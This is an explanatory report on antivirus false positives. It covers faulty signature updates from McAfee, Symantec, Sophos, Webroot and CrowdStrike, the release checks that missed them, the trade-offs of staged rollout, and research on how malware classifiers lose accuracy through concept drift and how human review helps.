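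Some vendors apparently still take the risk. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) lists excuses that vendors give for flagging clean files, including that the software is too new, that few of their customers use it, that nobody has complained, and that other vendors flag it too. AV-Comparatives generally rejects such excuses, and it sees vendors copying one another's detections increasingly often.

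The detailed results also show that one bad signature can affect the customers of several companies at once, because some products share a detection engine. A harmless package called Thinkgrinder set off 15 of the 20 products, but ten of those 15 used just three engines, from Bitdefender, Avast and Avira. Bitdefender, Total Defense and VIPRE, which share an engine, raised the same four false alarms.

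These tests have the same limitation as Symantec's store, since nobody has a complete collection of legitimate software. AV-Comparatives uses its counts to compare products, and does not claim that a product with two false alarms in the test would have only two elsewhere. AV-TEST, another testing organisation, uses hundreds of thousands of test cases from an archive of benign software that goes back 15 years. It removes tools such as password-recovery programs and commercial keyloggers, so that every remaining detection is clearly a mistake. This makes the scores fairer, but it leaves out files that are harmful or not depending on who uses them, and analysts also find those files difficult to judge.

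SE Labs (2026) found that false positives were not an issue for the home products it tested from April to June. These included Malwarebytes, which had raised 23 false alarms in another laboratory's test in March. The company may have improved its product in between, or the two laboratories may have used very different clean files.

Most false alarms in these tests involve programs with few users, because vendors quickly notice and fix a signature that blocks a popular program. AV-Comparatives still counts these false alarms, since an uncorrected signature that flags an obscure program today may match a widely used one later.

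## Updates that disabled legitimate software, and the release checks that failed

Occasionally an antivirus firm releases an update that wrongly flags part of Windows as malware, and thousands of computers stop working within hours. Firms normally say little about their release checks, but after these incidents they had to tell angry customers what had gone wrong.

### McAfee's update 5958

At 9 a.m. US Eastern time on 21 April 2010, McAfee released update 5958 to its virus definitions (a file of signatures). One signature was for the virus W32/Wecorl.a. In Prince's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (2010), McAfee spokesman Joris Evers describes the virus as a threat that attacks critical Windows programs and buries itself deep in memory.

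On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the signature also matched svchost.exe, the legitimate Windows program that runs background services such as networking. Malware often poses as one of these services. BetaNews' *One very false positive* points out that a signature for such malware will probably have to refer to svchost.exe, because that program launches it. McAfee's scanner should have removed only the malicious service, but it quarantined svchost.exe, moving the file to where it could not run, and on some machines deleted it. The computers then lost their network connection and restarted repeatedly.

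The day went as follows, in Eastern time:

- **9:00 a.m.** McAfee released the update.
- **9:54 a.m.** A customer started a thread about the problem on McAfee's support forum (assuming the forum showed Eastern time). It had 83 replies and more than 27,000 views when Krebs on Security (2010) first reported the story.
- **By 1:56 p.m.** McAfee announced that it had removed the update from its download servers for corporate users and would soon provide a replacement.
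- **3:04 p.m.** US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, published a warning, *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010).
- **By 3:51 p.m.** So many people were visiting McAfee's main support forum that it had stopped working.
- **By 5:08 p.m.** McAfee had released the replacement, number 5959, and a small patch that suppressed the bad signature.

In an interview reproduced in techjaguar's *Why it's time to move away from McAfee* (2010), a support specialist at Illinois State University who helped repair about 40 computers remembered waiting two or three hours for the replacement update, 5959. McAfee was still promising the replacement almost five hours after releasing the faulty update, so he may have counted from when his own machines failed.

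McAfee estimated that the update had affected less than 0.5% of its business customers and a smaller share of home users, but refused to say how many computers that was. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions guesses as high as 300,000. That is exactly 0.5% of the 60 million business users McAfee said it protected, so someone may have just multiplied the two figures. The true number depends on how many computers each affected customer had.

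Police in Kentucky reported problems, and emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without traumatic injuries. An analyst visiting Intel's headquarters saw laptops crash around him, according to AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010).

McAfee also said the fault affected only companies that had turned on a scan setting that was off by default. This annoyed some customers, who felt McAfee was blaming them. In *Who DAT McAfee Fail?* (Rothman, 2010), one customer complained to Rothman, who accepted that older versions of the scanner gave customers no way to turn the setting off.

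### Why central management could not undo the damage

Many companies distributed McAfee's updates with ePolicy Orchestrator, a program that lets an administrator update all the computers on a network from one place. In *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, Bruneau (2010) collected customer reports for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors problems on the internet. The reports suggested that ePolicy Orchestrator had spread the faulty update faster. But it could not repair the affected computers, because they had lost their network connection.

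It could still help computers that were working. One of Bruneau's readers used it to stop the faulty update from spreading and to send the previous definitions to some machines, but about 100 others were already stuck in a restart loop.

A technician had to start each of these computers in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, then copy in McAfee's patch and put svchost.exe back. USB sticks often failed because Windows needed svchost.exe to read them, so some technicians used CDs. One administrator repaired machines remotely by making them fetch the patch at startup, but this worked only if svchost.exe was still in place.

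On Thursday, McAfee released a tool that automated part of the repair, but someone still had to download it on a working computer and carry it to the broken one. The chief executive of a computer forensics firm estimated that each repair would take 30 minutes on average. At that rate, a company with 1,000 broken computers would have needed 500 hours of labour.

McAfee offered to reimburse home users' reasonable repair costs. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) called this unusual, because security firms had sometimes insured customers against missed malware but rarely against false positives. According to CRN's *McAfee Q1 Profits Decrease On Delayed Deals, Botched Antivirus Update*, McAfee expected the incident to cost it at least one or two cents per share.

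### The test that McAfee had changed

On the day of the release, Evers said that the signature "passed our quality testing". Late the next night, McAfee's support chief, Barry McPherson, said that the company had recently changed its quality assurance environment, the systems on which it tests updates, and that this had let the faulty file through. He did not say what had changed.

404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* gives a more detailed, second-hand account by someone who attended a question-and-answer session with a McAfee engineer and worked for an organisation where the update had hit thousands of computers. According to this account, an employee with about 15 years at McAfee had altered the test environment to match the systems of a government defence customer. Nobody restored the standard setup afterwards, so the tests missed the false positive on Windows XP Service Pack 3.

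If this is right, the staff who released 5958 had no warning that anything was wrong, because without the missing test, the results would have looked like those for any good update.

The engineer also reportedly said that McAfee could not quickly withdraw an update, because it copied each one to many servers and had no central server to switch off. Evers had said that McAfee "quickly removed" the file from all its download servers, though the two may only have meant different things by "quickly".

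David DeWalt, McAfee's chief executive at the time of the incident, gave a more dramatic account in Cyber Defense Magazine's *CDM Exclusive Future of Cybersecurity Whitepaper with Dr. David G. DeWalt* (2018). He said the update wiped out every computer in 1,672 companies in 16 minutes before an engineer noticed and withdrew it. He also attributed the original threat to a foreign government, whereas a news report republished by ITBusiness.ca in 2010 called it a low-threat virus. The whitepaper is promotional and appeared eight years after the incident, so its precise figures are doubtful.

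### Symantec, Sophos and Webroot

Symantec had made a similar mistake in China three years before McAfee. At about 1 a.m. Beijing time on 18 May 2007, an update to its Norton software identified two Windows files, netapi32.dll and lsasrv.dll, as a malicious program called Haxdoor. Virus Bulletin's *Norton FP trashes Chinese systems* (2007) reports that this happened only on some Simplified Chinese versions of Windows XP with certain patches installed. Affected computers kept running until someone restarted them, then showed only a blue screen.

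The incident lasted a few hours. Virus Bulletin's *Symantec sued for false positive* (2007) reports tens of thousands of affected users, while Neowin's *Norton Antivirus targets Windows files on Chinese computers* cites counts from 7,000 to several million. Users had to replace the two files from a CD. One user, a lawyer in Guangdong, sued for about $213.

Symantec's spokesman admitted that the company had handled the update badly but did not identify the check that failed. The fault affected only those versions of the files, which suggests that the test collection lacked them. Symantec's engineers later blamed a similar gap for the false positives from IBM's signature method.

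Sophos gave the most detailed account of human error. On 19 September 2012, it released a signature that flagged software updaters, including Sophos's own. According to the company's report, quoted in the iTnews article *Sophos pins anti-virus bug on human error*, an analyst had coded the detection rule incorrectly. The rule then passed a 12-step testing procedure. Sophos blamed a mistake in code review, another in interpreting the test results, and a mismatch between test environments. The company normally tested updates against tens of millions of files and checked specifically for false positives.

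Sophos soon had a fix, but many computers could not receive it because the scanner had quarantined the updater. Former employee Carole Theriault called it "the worst catch-22 ever" in a podcast published with Bisson's *Webroot causes massive headaches after falsely flagging Windows files as malicious*.

Sophos said most customers had default settings or a cloud lookup service that limited the damage. Customers who had set the software to delete or move suspicious files were worse off. At one medical facility, the software removed a component of the patient records program, and the program would not open. The facility's administrator described this to the SANS Internet Storm Center as a threat to patient safety.

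Webroot withdrew its bad update much faster. On 24 April 2017, its software began quarantining Windows files and other legitimate programs as a generic trojan, and blocking Facebook as a phishing site. Webroot's *Critical Service Announcement* explains that the company had wrongly classified as bad a folder that malware often targets. It pulled the update after 13 minutes, but by then many computers had already quarantined the files.

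Home users could restore the files themselves, but this was impractical for firms that managed computers for hundreds of clients. Webroot released a repair tool for business customers two days later, according to its *False Positive Issue* (2017) statement. In the meantime, it warned customers not to uninstall the product, because doing so would make the quarantined files unrecoverable.

### CrowdStrike's missing input

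The largest failure of this kind happened on 19 July 2024. An update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). A rule in the update made CrowdStrike's own software read from an invalid part of the computer's memory. This was not a false positive, because the update did not flag any legitimate file.

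An earlier faulty update from Trend Micro took up as much as 100% of a computer's processing power, according to eWeek's *McAfee Gaffe Causes Chaos*. CrowdStrike's faulty update did more damage because part of its software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike sends two kinds of update to its sensor, the program on customers' computers. New versions of the sensor contain code and go out in stages, first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters. Rapid updates contain only detection rules and, in 2024, went to everyone at once. The update of 19 July was a rapid one. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how it failed:

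1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the way Windows programs communicate. Its definition listed 21 inputs for a rule to examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. Every rule that CrowdStrike used in development tests accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it. The first four rules sent to customers, in March and April, worked for the same reason.
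3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules. One required a particular value for the 21st input.
4. A program called the Content Validator checked both rules against the definition, which said that there were 21 inputs, and passed them.
5. On customers' computers, the sensor looked for the 21st input, read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

The validator and the new rule relied on the same wrong number, so the validator could not catch the mistake. Running the rule on one ordinary Windows computer would probably have revealed it. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company relied instead on its March tests, the validator and the success of the earlier rules.

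CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Ten days after that, about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

CrowdStrike then fixed the fault at several points. Its build tools now check the number of inputs, and the sensor checks that an input exists before reading it. Staff test every new rule, and automated tests require a specific value for each input in turn. The company also began releasing rapid updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

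| Update | What it affected | Error | Failed check | Withdrawn after | Computers affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec, 2007 | Two Windows files | Signature matched them | Unknown | A few hours | 7,000 to millions, depending on the source | Replace files from a CD |
| McAfee, 2010 | svchost.exe | Signature too broad | Tests in an altered environment | Under five hours | Thousands; guesses up to 300,000 | Mostly by hand |
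| Sophos, 2012 | Updaters, including its own | Analyst miscoded a rule | Code review, reading of results, test environment | Unknown | Hundreds at one site | Often by hand |
| Webroot, 2017 | Windows files and other programs | Folder classified as bad | Unknown | 13 minutes | Unknown | By hand, then a tool after two days |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Windows itself | Rule used a missing input | Validator and limited tests | 78 minutes | Over 8.5 million | 99% of sensors online after ten days |

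### Whether another approval would have helped

Sophos already had people checking the rule, but a reviewer missed the coding error and somebody misread the test results. Another reviewer might have read the results correctly, but might also have assumed the rule was safe because it had passed so many steps. Sophos responded partly with automation. Softpedia's *Sophos Blames Update Incident on Error Made by Analyst, Other Factors* reports that the company began rerunning all tests on a signature file after any system failure or critical error.

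Another approver at McAfee would probably have seen clean test results. To catch the fault from those results, the approver would have had to ask which versions of Windows the tests covered. Someone reading the signature might have noticed that it concerned a critical Windows file and asked for an extra test. McAfee later added checks for such signatures.

CrowdStrike's new rule matched its written definition, so an approver reading it would have had to compare that definition with the sensor's code to find the fault. The code was several months old and had caused no trouble, and few people would check it for a routine update. Running the rule would have taken less expertise and been more likely to reveal the fault.

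Human approval might have helped most at Webroot. A reviewer asked to confirm that everything in a folder was malicious could have checked what the folder normally contained. But Webroot did not say whether a person or a machine had made the classification, so someone may already have checked and got it wrong. Symantec disclosed too little to judge whether approval would have helped, although few reviewers would know by sight which signatures matched one language version of a Windows file.

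In the McAfee and CrowdStrike cases, then, requiring another approval would have done little unless the approver had new evidence. A simple trial could have provided it. After an earlier McAfee update wrongly quarantined legitimate programs, eWeek argued that scanning several typical Windows systems would have revealed the problem. It also warned that some faults are harder to find, because the scanner also checks files as programs use them, and a tester would have to run each program thoroughly to trigger those checks.

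McAfee planned to add more tests rather than just more approval. According to 404 Tech Support, it intended to run updates through its main laboratory, a second laboratory and its own IT department, and to let customers submit copies of their standard computer setups for testing. It also planned automated controls on changes to the test environment. These controls would address the reported cause directly, since tests at all three sites could miss the same fault if their test environments had the same gap.

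### Staged release and the price of waiting

Staged release limits the damage from faults that every test has missed. CrowdStrike's new system sends each rule first to a small "canary" group, then to successively larger ones. After each step, the company waits and collects data on crashes, slow performance and sudden increases in detections. If something looks wrong, it withdraws the rule.

The waiting period has to be long enough for the fault to appear. Symantec's bad update in 2007 did not stop a computer until somebody restarted it, so an hour without crashes would have proved little. A sudden rise in Haxdoor detections would have been an earlier warning. McAfee's update cut computers off from the network, so they could not have reported the failure. The vendor has to treat it as a sign of trouble when a group of computers suddenly stops reporting.

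The canary group also needs to resemble the vendor's customers. If Symantec had tried its 2007 update only on computers in its American offices, the update could have passed no matter how many computers took part. If a fault affects 0.5% of computers, a random group of 10,000 should include about 50 affected ones, but a fault that affects one computer in 100,000 would probably not show up.

The main cost of staged release is that most customers get new protection later. Suppose a vendor protects ten million computers. It sends an update to 10,000 of them, then to a total of 100,000, then one million, then all ten million, waiting an hour between steps. During an outbreak, malware would infect 2,000 of these computers an hour if none had the update. Compared with immediate release, the extra infections are:

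2,000 × 0.999 + 2,000 × 0.99 + 2,000 × 0.9 ≈ 5,778

If a faulty update disables every computer that receives it, staging limits the damage to 10,000 computers and saves 9,990,000. If the fault affects only 0.5% of computers, staging saves 49,950. Dividing these savings by the extra infections shows how common faulty updates must be before staging prevents more harm than it causes. This calculation assumes that an infected computer is as bad as a disabled one and that the vendor notices the fault within the first hour.

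| Infections an hour without the update | Extra infections from staging | Break-even if a fault disables all computers | Break-even if it disables 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5,778 | 1 faulty update in 1,729 | 1 in 9 |
| 20 | 58 | 1 in 173,000 | 1 in 864 |

In a severe outbreak, three hours of staging makes sense only if the vendor fears a very widespread fault or has unusual doubts about the update. For a routine update, the delay does little harm. Real outbreaks tend to grow, and stolen data can be worse than a day without a computer, so the example probably understates the harm of waiting in an emergency. When many customers are under attack, a vendor could shorten the waits but still try the update on a few computers first.

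CrowdStrike's update of July 2024 was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Some customers might have benefited from getting it quickly, but it was not meant to stop an outbreak already under way. CrowdStrike still sent it through a system designed for speed. Releasing it in stages would have done little harm, and the crash would have appeared soon after the first computers received the update.

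The delay from staging matters little against malware as fast as Slammer, because a signature would arrive too late even without it. Most threats leave more time. Rothman put the usual wait for a signature against a new attack at 8 to 18 hours, so three hours of staging would lengthen it by between a sixth and just over a third.

### Protecting files and reversing updates

A vendor can also stop its software from removing certain files, even when they match a malware signature. McAfee planned a list of protected Windows files after the 2010 incident. It intended to use an existing service that compared a file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, with a database on McAfee's servers.

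The list has to identify files by their contents, because malware can copy a name. One of Bruneau's readers tried to avoid the McAfee problem by setting the scanner to ignore anything called svchost.exe, which could also have let through malware with that name. A fingerprint computed from the contents avoids this, because any change to the file changes the fingerprint. But the vendor needs the fingerprint of every genuine version, and a list might lack versions like those affected by Symantec's 2007 fault, which occurred only with certain combinations of language and patches.

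An offline computer can't look up fingerprints on a server, so the most important ones need to be on the computer itself. Even a complete list of Windows files would not have protected the medical records program that Sophos disabled. It also would not have prevented CrowdStrike's fault, because the sensor crashed Windows without removing a file.

Withdrawing a bad update from the server protects computers that have not yet received it, but the others need a way to roll back, or return to the previous version, by themselves. The affected computers running McAfee had lost their network connection, and many of those running Sophos had lost their updater. One of Bruneau's readers found that deleting the bad definitions by hand and restarting made the computer use the old ones again. Software could do this automatically if it kept the last working version and returned to it after, say, two failed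 starts.

An automatic rollback would need to run before the faulty update loads, or it would crash too. It could also weaken security, because an attacker who could make a computer crash repeatedly might force it back to definitions that did not recognise the attacker's malware. The vendor could reduce this risk by letting the computer roll back only one version and by promptly sending a corrected update.

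Returning to old definitions does not bring back files that the scanner has already removed. Webroot reversed its wrong verdicts on its servers, but customers still had to get their files out of quarantine. To make removed files recoverable, Sophos planned to replace its "Delete" option with a quarantine. This leaves some real malware on the disk in a disabled form, but that is a small drawback compared with being able to correct a mistake. Designers of AI agents face a similar choice about irreversible actions.

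### Letting customers choose when to update

Some McAfee customers avoided the 2010 failure because they installed updates in stages. One told the SANS Internet Storm Center that their company tried each update on a small pilot group and then released it to larger groups in tiers. Another asked how a large company could manage this when updates arrived daily or several times a day.

Rothman compared three policies for installing updates. Most customers installed them automatically, which gave them the fastest protection but exposed them to every fault. Testing each update first was safer, but Rothman thought there were too many updates for this to be practical. Rothman suggested that most companies could instead wait a day or two and watch for reports of problems. They could install an update sooner during an attack.

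Other advisers preferred a shorter wait. In Prince's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach* (2010), the Gartner analyst John Pescatore recommends waiting a few hours, or at least installing the update on one standard company computer and restarting it. This check would have caught McAfee's fault if the company used Windows XP Service Pack 3 with the affected setting. It would also have caught Symantec's fault, because the affected computers failed on restart.

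Some customers asked McAfee to automate the delay with a feature that would install each update on a test group, wait a set time such as four hours, and then release it to everyone else. Unless somebody was watching or the software checked that the test computers still worked, the update would go out even if they had all crashed.

Customer control also has to cover the updates that can cause harm. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike's customers could choose to run a sensor one or two versions behind the latest. That choice did not apply to rapid updates, so customers who had chosen an older sensor still received the faulty rule if their sensor was version 7.11 or later.

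404 Tech Support described the advice to delay updates as letting "somebody else suffer" and asked what would happen if everybody did it. Faults would then take longer to appear, and everyone would have older protection in the meantime. In practice, the first to install an update would often be small companies and home users, who leave automatic updates on and have no staff to repair a broken computer. If the vendor stages the release, it can start with many kinds of computer whose owners have agreed to the risk.

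## How detectors lose accuracy as malware and software change

A detector can pass every release check and still lose accuracy afterwards, because the files it has to judge keep changing. Researchers call this change concept drift, and it makes the detector's training data out of date. Many published tests don't properly account for drift, so they overstate how well detectors will perform in use.

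### Why tests give better results than real use

The most obvious change is in the malware, as malware authors invent new families and alter old ones. Cross-validation, a common way to test classifiers, doesn't measure how this change affects accuracy. A researcher randomly divides a collection of files into, say, ten parts, trains the classifier on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Variants of the same family end up in different parts, so the classifier has usually been trained on close relatives of the malware it is tested on. In real use, it also has to detect new families before anyone has examples to train it on.

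Legitimate software changes too. Miller and colleagues set their classifier's false positive rate to 1% across all benign submissions, but it wrongly flagged 2% of a large group of benign programs the first time they appeared. Many programs reach VirusTotal more than once, and by the second time the classifier may have trained on them. A test with many familiar programs therefore underestimates how many false positives new software will cause. Symantec also saw unexpected false positives when it used IBM's signature method on home computers, although in that case the software was different because the customers were different.

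A file's label can also change while the file stays the same. Vendors often miss new malware at first and correct their verdicts weeks or months later. A researcher who collects the labels after that trains the classifier on corrected labels that nobody had when the files first appeared.

### Training on labels from the future

Miller and colleagues measured how much the corrected labels matter. They tested the same classifier in three ways, without human reviews, at a false-positive rate of 0.5%:

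| Order of files | Training labels | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Final | 92% |
| By date | Final | 91% |
| By date | Available at the time | 72% |

Putting the files in date order lowered the result by only one point. Nearly all the inflation came from the labels.

Suppose a program reaches VirusTotal in week 1 and no product flags it. Nobody submits it again until week 10, when many products do.

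- **Week 5:** The firm retrains its classifier. The latest scan found nothing, so the classifier learns that programs like this are harmless.
- **Week 6:** A variant arrives, and the classifier lets it through.
- **Week 10:** The new scan changes the label to malicious, and the next retraining corrects the mistake.

In a test that uses final labels, the week 5 classifier would already have learned that the program was malicious and would probably have caught the variant in week 6.

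A firm could have done better by scanning the program again in week 2 or 3, since some products may have started flagging it by then. Miller and colleagues estimated the benefit by giving the classifier each program's final label a fixed time after the program first appeared. At a false-positive rate of 1%, detection rose from 76% to 80% with a four-week delay and 84% with a one-week delay. With final labels from the start, it was 92%. Frequent scanning would probably help less than these estimates suggest, because some malware goes undetected for much longer than four weeks.

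### Rules for a fair test

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules for testing malware classifiers:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. The benign and malicious files in each test period must come from the same dates.
3. The test must contain a realistic share of malware.

The second rule stops a classifier from succeeding just by recognising how old a file is. For example, each version of Android adds new functions. If the benign apps in a collection are newer than the malicious ones, a classifier can learn to label any app that uses a new function as harmless.

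For the third rule, they found estimates that between 6% and 19% of Android apps were malicious, and settled on 10%.

They also proposed a measure called area under time (AUT), which summarises a detector's performance over a series of test periods. If *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are its scores in *n* periods, then:

AUT = [(*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2 + (*f*₂ + *f*₃)/2 + … + (*f*ₙ₋₁ + *f*ₙ)/2] / (*n* − 1)

Suppose a detector scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, so its AUT is 0.70. Another detector that scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 has an AUT of 0.75. The first detector would do better in a test in the first month, but the second is better over the whole period. The monthly scores are still useful, because you cannot tell from an AUT of 0.70 that the first detector ended at 0.5.

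### How far published detectors fell

Pendlebury and colleagues applied their rules to two well-known Android detectors. Drebin uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid looks at how the functions in an app call one another. The collection contained 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. In the tests that followed date order, the detectors trained on the first year and faced apps from the next two. The table gives their F1 scores:

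| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods, 10% malware | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Date order, but 90% malware in training and testing | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The decline is invisible in the last row because malware makes up an unrealistically large share of the test. With so few benign apps, a detector can raise very few false alarms, so its precision looks excellent. MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on a collection that was 86% malware.

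A third detector, which applied deep learning to Drebin's features, had the best AUT of the three over the two years, at 0.64. Drebin did better in the first few months, and the two would have looked about equal if the data had been split at random.

Even these results may overstate accuracy. The three rules cover the dates of the files but not the dates of their labels, so a test can follow all three and still train on labels that were corrected later. Pendlebury and colleagues also left out apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, about 13% of the source collection, though a detector in real use has to judge those too.

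### Sending unfamiliar files to a person

A classifier that has become out of date could pass the files it is likely to get wrong to an analyst. Transcend, a system that Jordaney and colleagues published in 2017, does this by checking whether each new file resembles past members of the class the classifier has chosen. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, describe the method and a faster successor, Transcendent. It works as follows:

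1. The classifier makes a prediction, such as "benign".
2. The system scores how unusual the file is for a benign file. With a classifier like Drebin, a file is more unusual the closer it lies to the boundary between benign and malicious.
3. It calculates the share of known benign files that are at least as unusual.
4. If that share is below a threshold, the system rejects the prediction and sets the file aside for a person.

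Suppose the system compares a new file with 1,000 known benign files, and the threshold is 5%. If 400 of them are at least as unusual as the new file, the share is 40% and the prediction stands. If only 30 are, the share is 3% and an analyst gets the file.

Developers choose the thresholds by testing the method on files with known labels. Transcend had to retrain the classifier once for every training file, which would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on Barbero and colleagues' collection. One version of Transcendent instead sets aside some of the training files for the comparison, and it took 11.5 hours.

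Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Without rejecting any predictions, its AUT was 0.48. When one version of Transcendent rejected some predictions, the AUT for the rest was 0.83. Rejecting predictions based on the classifier's own probabilities achieved only 0.53.

The F1 for the rejected apps was zero, which means the classifier would have missed all the malware among them. Barbero and colleagues conclude that it would have misclassified every rejected app. But F1 does not count correctly classified benign apps, so analysts might also have received many harmless apps that the classifier had got right.

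*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) compared several Android detectors and found that a simple confidence score sometimes picked out risky files as well as, or better than, more complicated methods designed for concept drift. The paper did not test Transcendent, but its result is a good reason to try the simple score first.

### What rejection does to staffing

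Barbero and colleagues set their thresholds to reject less than 15% of apps, or about 20 a day in their collection. The rate rose over the years and averaged 26 a day, which was manageable only because the collection was small.

Suppose a firm receives 300,000 files a day and an analyst needs 2.25 minutes for each rejected one:

- **2% rejected:** 6,000 files × 2.25 minutes = 225 hours a day, or about 28 people working eight hours.
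- **15% rejected:** 45,000 files × 2.25 minutes ≈ 1,690 hours a day, or about 211 people.

If the firm has 28 analysts and the rejection rate rises to 15%, they will leave 39,000 files unexamined every day. The firm could loosen the threshold until the queue is short enough, but the classifier would then classify more unfamiliar files itself just as it was becoming less reliable. A rising rejection rate is still a warning that the classifier needs retraining, even if nobody can examine all the rejected files.

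Pendlebury and colleagues compared rejection with monthly retraining, using Drebin and the same two years of test apps. For retraining, people would label the apps the classifier was least certain about.

| Method | Apps for people to examine | AUT |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0.58 |
| Rejection | 10,283 | 0.72 |
| Retraining on 1% of new apps | 709 | 0.71 |
| Retraining on 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 |
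| Retraining on 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 |
| Retraining on all | 71,988 | 0.82 |

Labelling 709 apps improved the classifier's score (AUT) about as much as rejecting 10,283 apps. But only rejection stops the classifier from acting on a doubtful app today, and the score for rejection is calculated without the rejected apps. Rejection can also lower the score. MaMaDroid's AUT fell from 0.32 to 0.28 after it rejected 3,595 apps.

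A firm may not need to retrain its malware classifier on a fixed schedule. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) found that retraining only after detecting drift gave much higher accuracy than never retraining, and only slightly lower accuracy than retraining at regular intervals. However, the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) warns that even retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time.

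### A classifier that learns when to ask

Transcendent adds a reject option to a classifier that is already trained. *DRMD* instead trains a classifier to choose between "malicious", "benign" and "reject". Training rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones, and it weights malware ten times as heavily as benign apps. Rejecting an app brings a small reward if the classifier's next choice would have been wrong, and a large penalty if it would have been right.

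The researchers tried this on one set of Android apps from 2021 to 2023, describing each app in two ways. With 10,000 features, the classifier rejected 53 apps a month, about 1%, and had an AUT of 0.67. With a compact set of 379 features, it rejected 630 a month, about 14%, and its AUT was only 0.54. A poor description of the files can therefore create a lot of extra work for analysts.

The rejected apps were not always enough for retraining. When the researchers retrained the 10,000-feature version only on the apps it rejected, it rejected just eight a month and its AUT fell to 0.63. When they added uncertain apps to bring the total to 400 labels a month, its AUT rose to 0.79. A firm therefore has to budget separately for deciding risky cases and for labelling useful training examples.

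This approach did not always perform best. On apps from 2014 to 2018, with the larger feature set and 400 labels a month, the best conventional classifier still scored seven points higher.

### Detection rules written by a language model

*Trident* tries to avoid monthly labelling by using features that change more slowly. Malware authors can easily alter a file's size or contents, but they find it harder to change what the program has to do, such as setting itself to run whenever the computer restarts.

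Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated 13,998 detection rules from sandbox reports on 4,307 malicious Windows programs, all from the first month of the collection. The researchers tested each rule on that month's 7,006 benign programs and discarded any that matched even one. After this and some other checks, 8,648 rules remained.

The test on benign programs was essential. When Gemini judged reports directly, it caught 96.2% of malware but wrongly flagged 8.8% of benign programs. It treated one harmless program as suspicious partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. The researchers had Gemini turn this reasoning into a rule, which matched 158 of the benign programs.

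The full system combines the rules, Gemini's own verdict and a conventional classifier in a majority vote. These are the average results over the following 12 months:

| Detector | New labels each month | Malware caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional classifier | None | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Same classifier, retrained | 1% of files | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Rules and Gemini | None | 93.6% | 0.24% |
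| All three combined | None | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The combined system used no new labels and did slightly better than monthly retraining, which used labels for 1% of files. That 1% was only about 66 files a month in this experiment, but it could be a large number for a firm that receives hundreds of thousands of files a day.

The test files dated from 2019 and 2020, so Gemini's training data might have included information about them. To check whether this explained the results, the researchers generated new rules from 2026 malware and tested them on 589 other samples from that year. The new rules caught 93.9%, close to the 94.2% that rules alone had caught among the older files, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. But the samples used to generate and test the new rules came from the same year, so the check does not show how well the rules keep working as malware changes. The researchers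 also had no benign programs from 2026, so they could not measure how often the rules would flag new legitimate software.

The system also needs a sandbox report for every file, which can take five minutes or more, and its rules mostly miss malware that crashes or stays inactive in the sandbox.

### Fewer labels, but different work for experts

Some researchers have tried to remove human labelling altogether. In *LFreeDA*, Li and Bertino (2025) train a model on old labelled files and new unlabelled ones, use it to label the new files, and discard the labels that look unreliable. Their method performed as well as other methods that were given the correct labels for 300 new files.

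This seems to contradict Minnei and colleagues, who found that a classifier retrained only on its own labels did worse than one that was never retrained. The results may differ because the classifier in Minnei and colleagues' study had learned nothing from the new files before it labelled them, whereas Li and Bertino's had. *ADAPT* (2025) combines automatic labels with human ones and reports modest further gains.

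In other systems, experts give more information about fewer files. In *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024), an analyst corrects both the malware's family name and the system's description of its behaviour, such as "remote control" or "stealthy download". Analysts could examine over 80% fewer files and still bring the classifier to 90% accuracy. The advantage over ordinary retraining shrank as analysts reviewed more files, with F1 scores 168% higher at ten files but only 6% higher at 100.

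*AsmRAG* (2026) removes the retraining step. A language model compares a program's code with known malware and identifies the function that led to the detection. If an analyst confirms the detection, the file joins the reference collection and immediately helps identify similar files. Checking the model's explanation should be quicker for the analyst than starting from nothing, but it brings back the risk of automation bias.

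These methods reduce the number of files experts have to label, and they change what the experts do. Somebody still has to label the first month's files for a system like Trident, decide the cases a classifier rejects, and check explanations.

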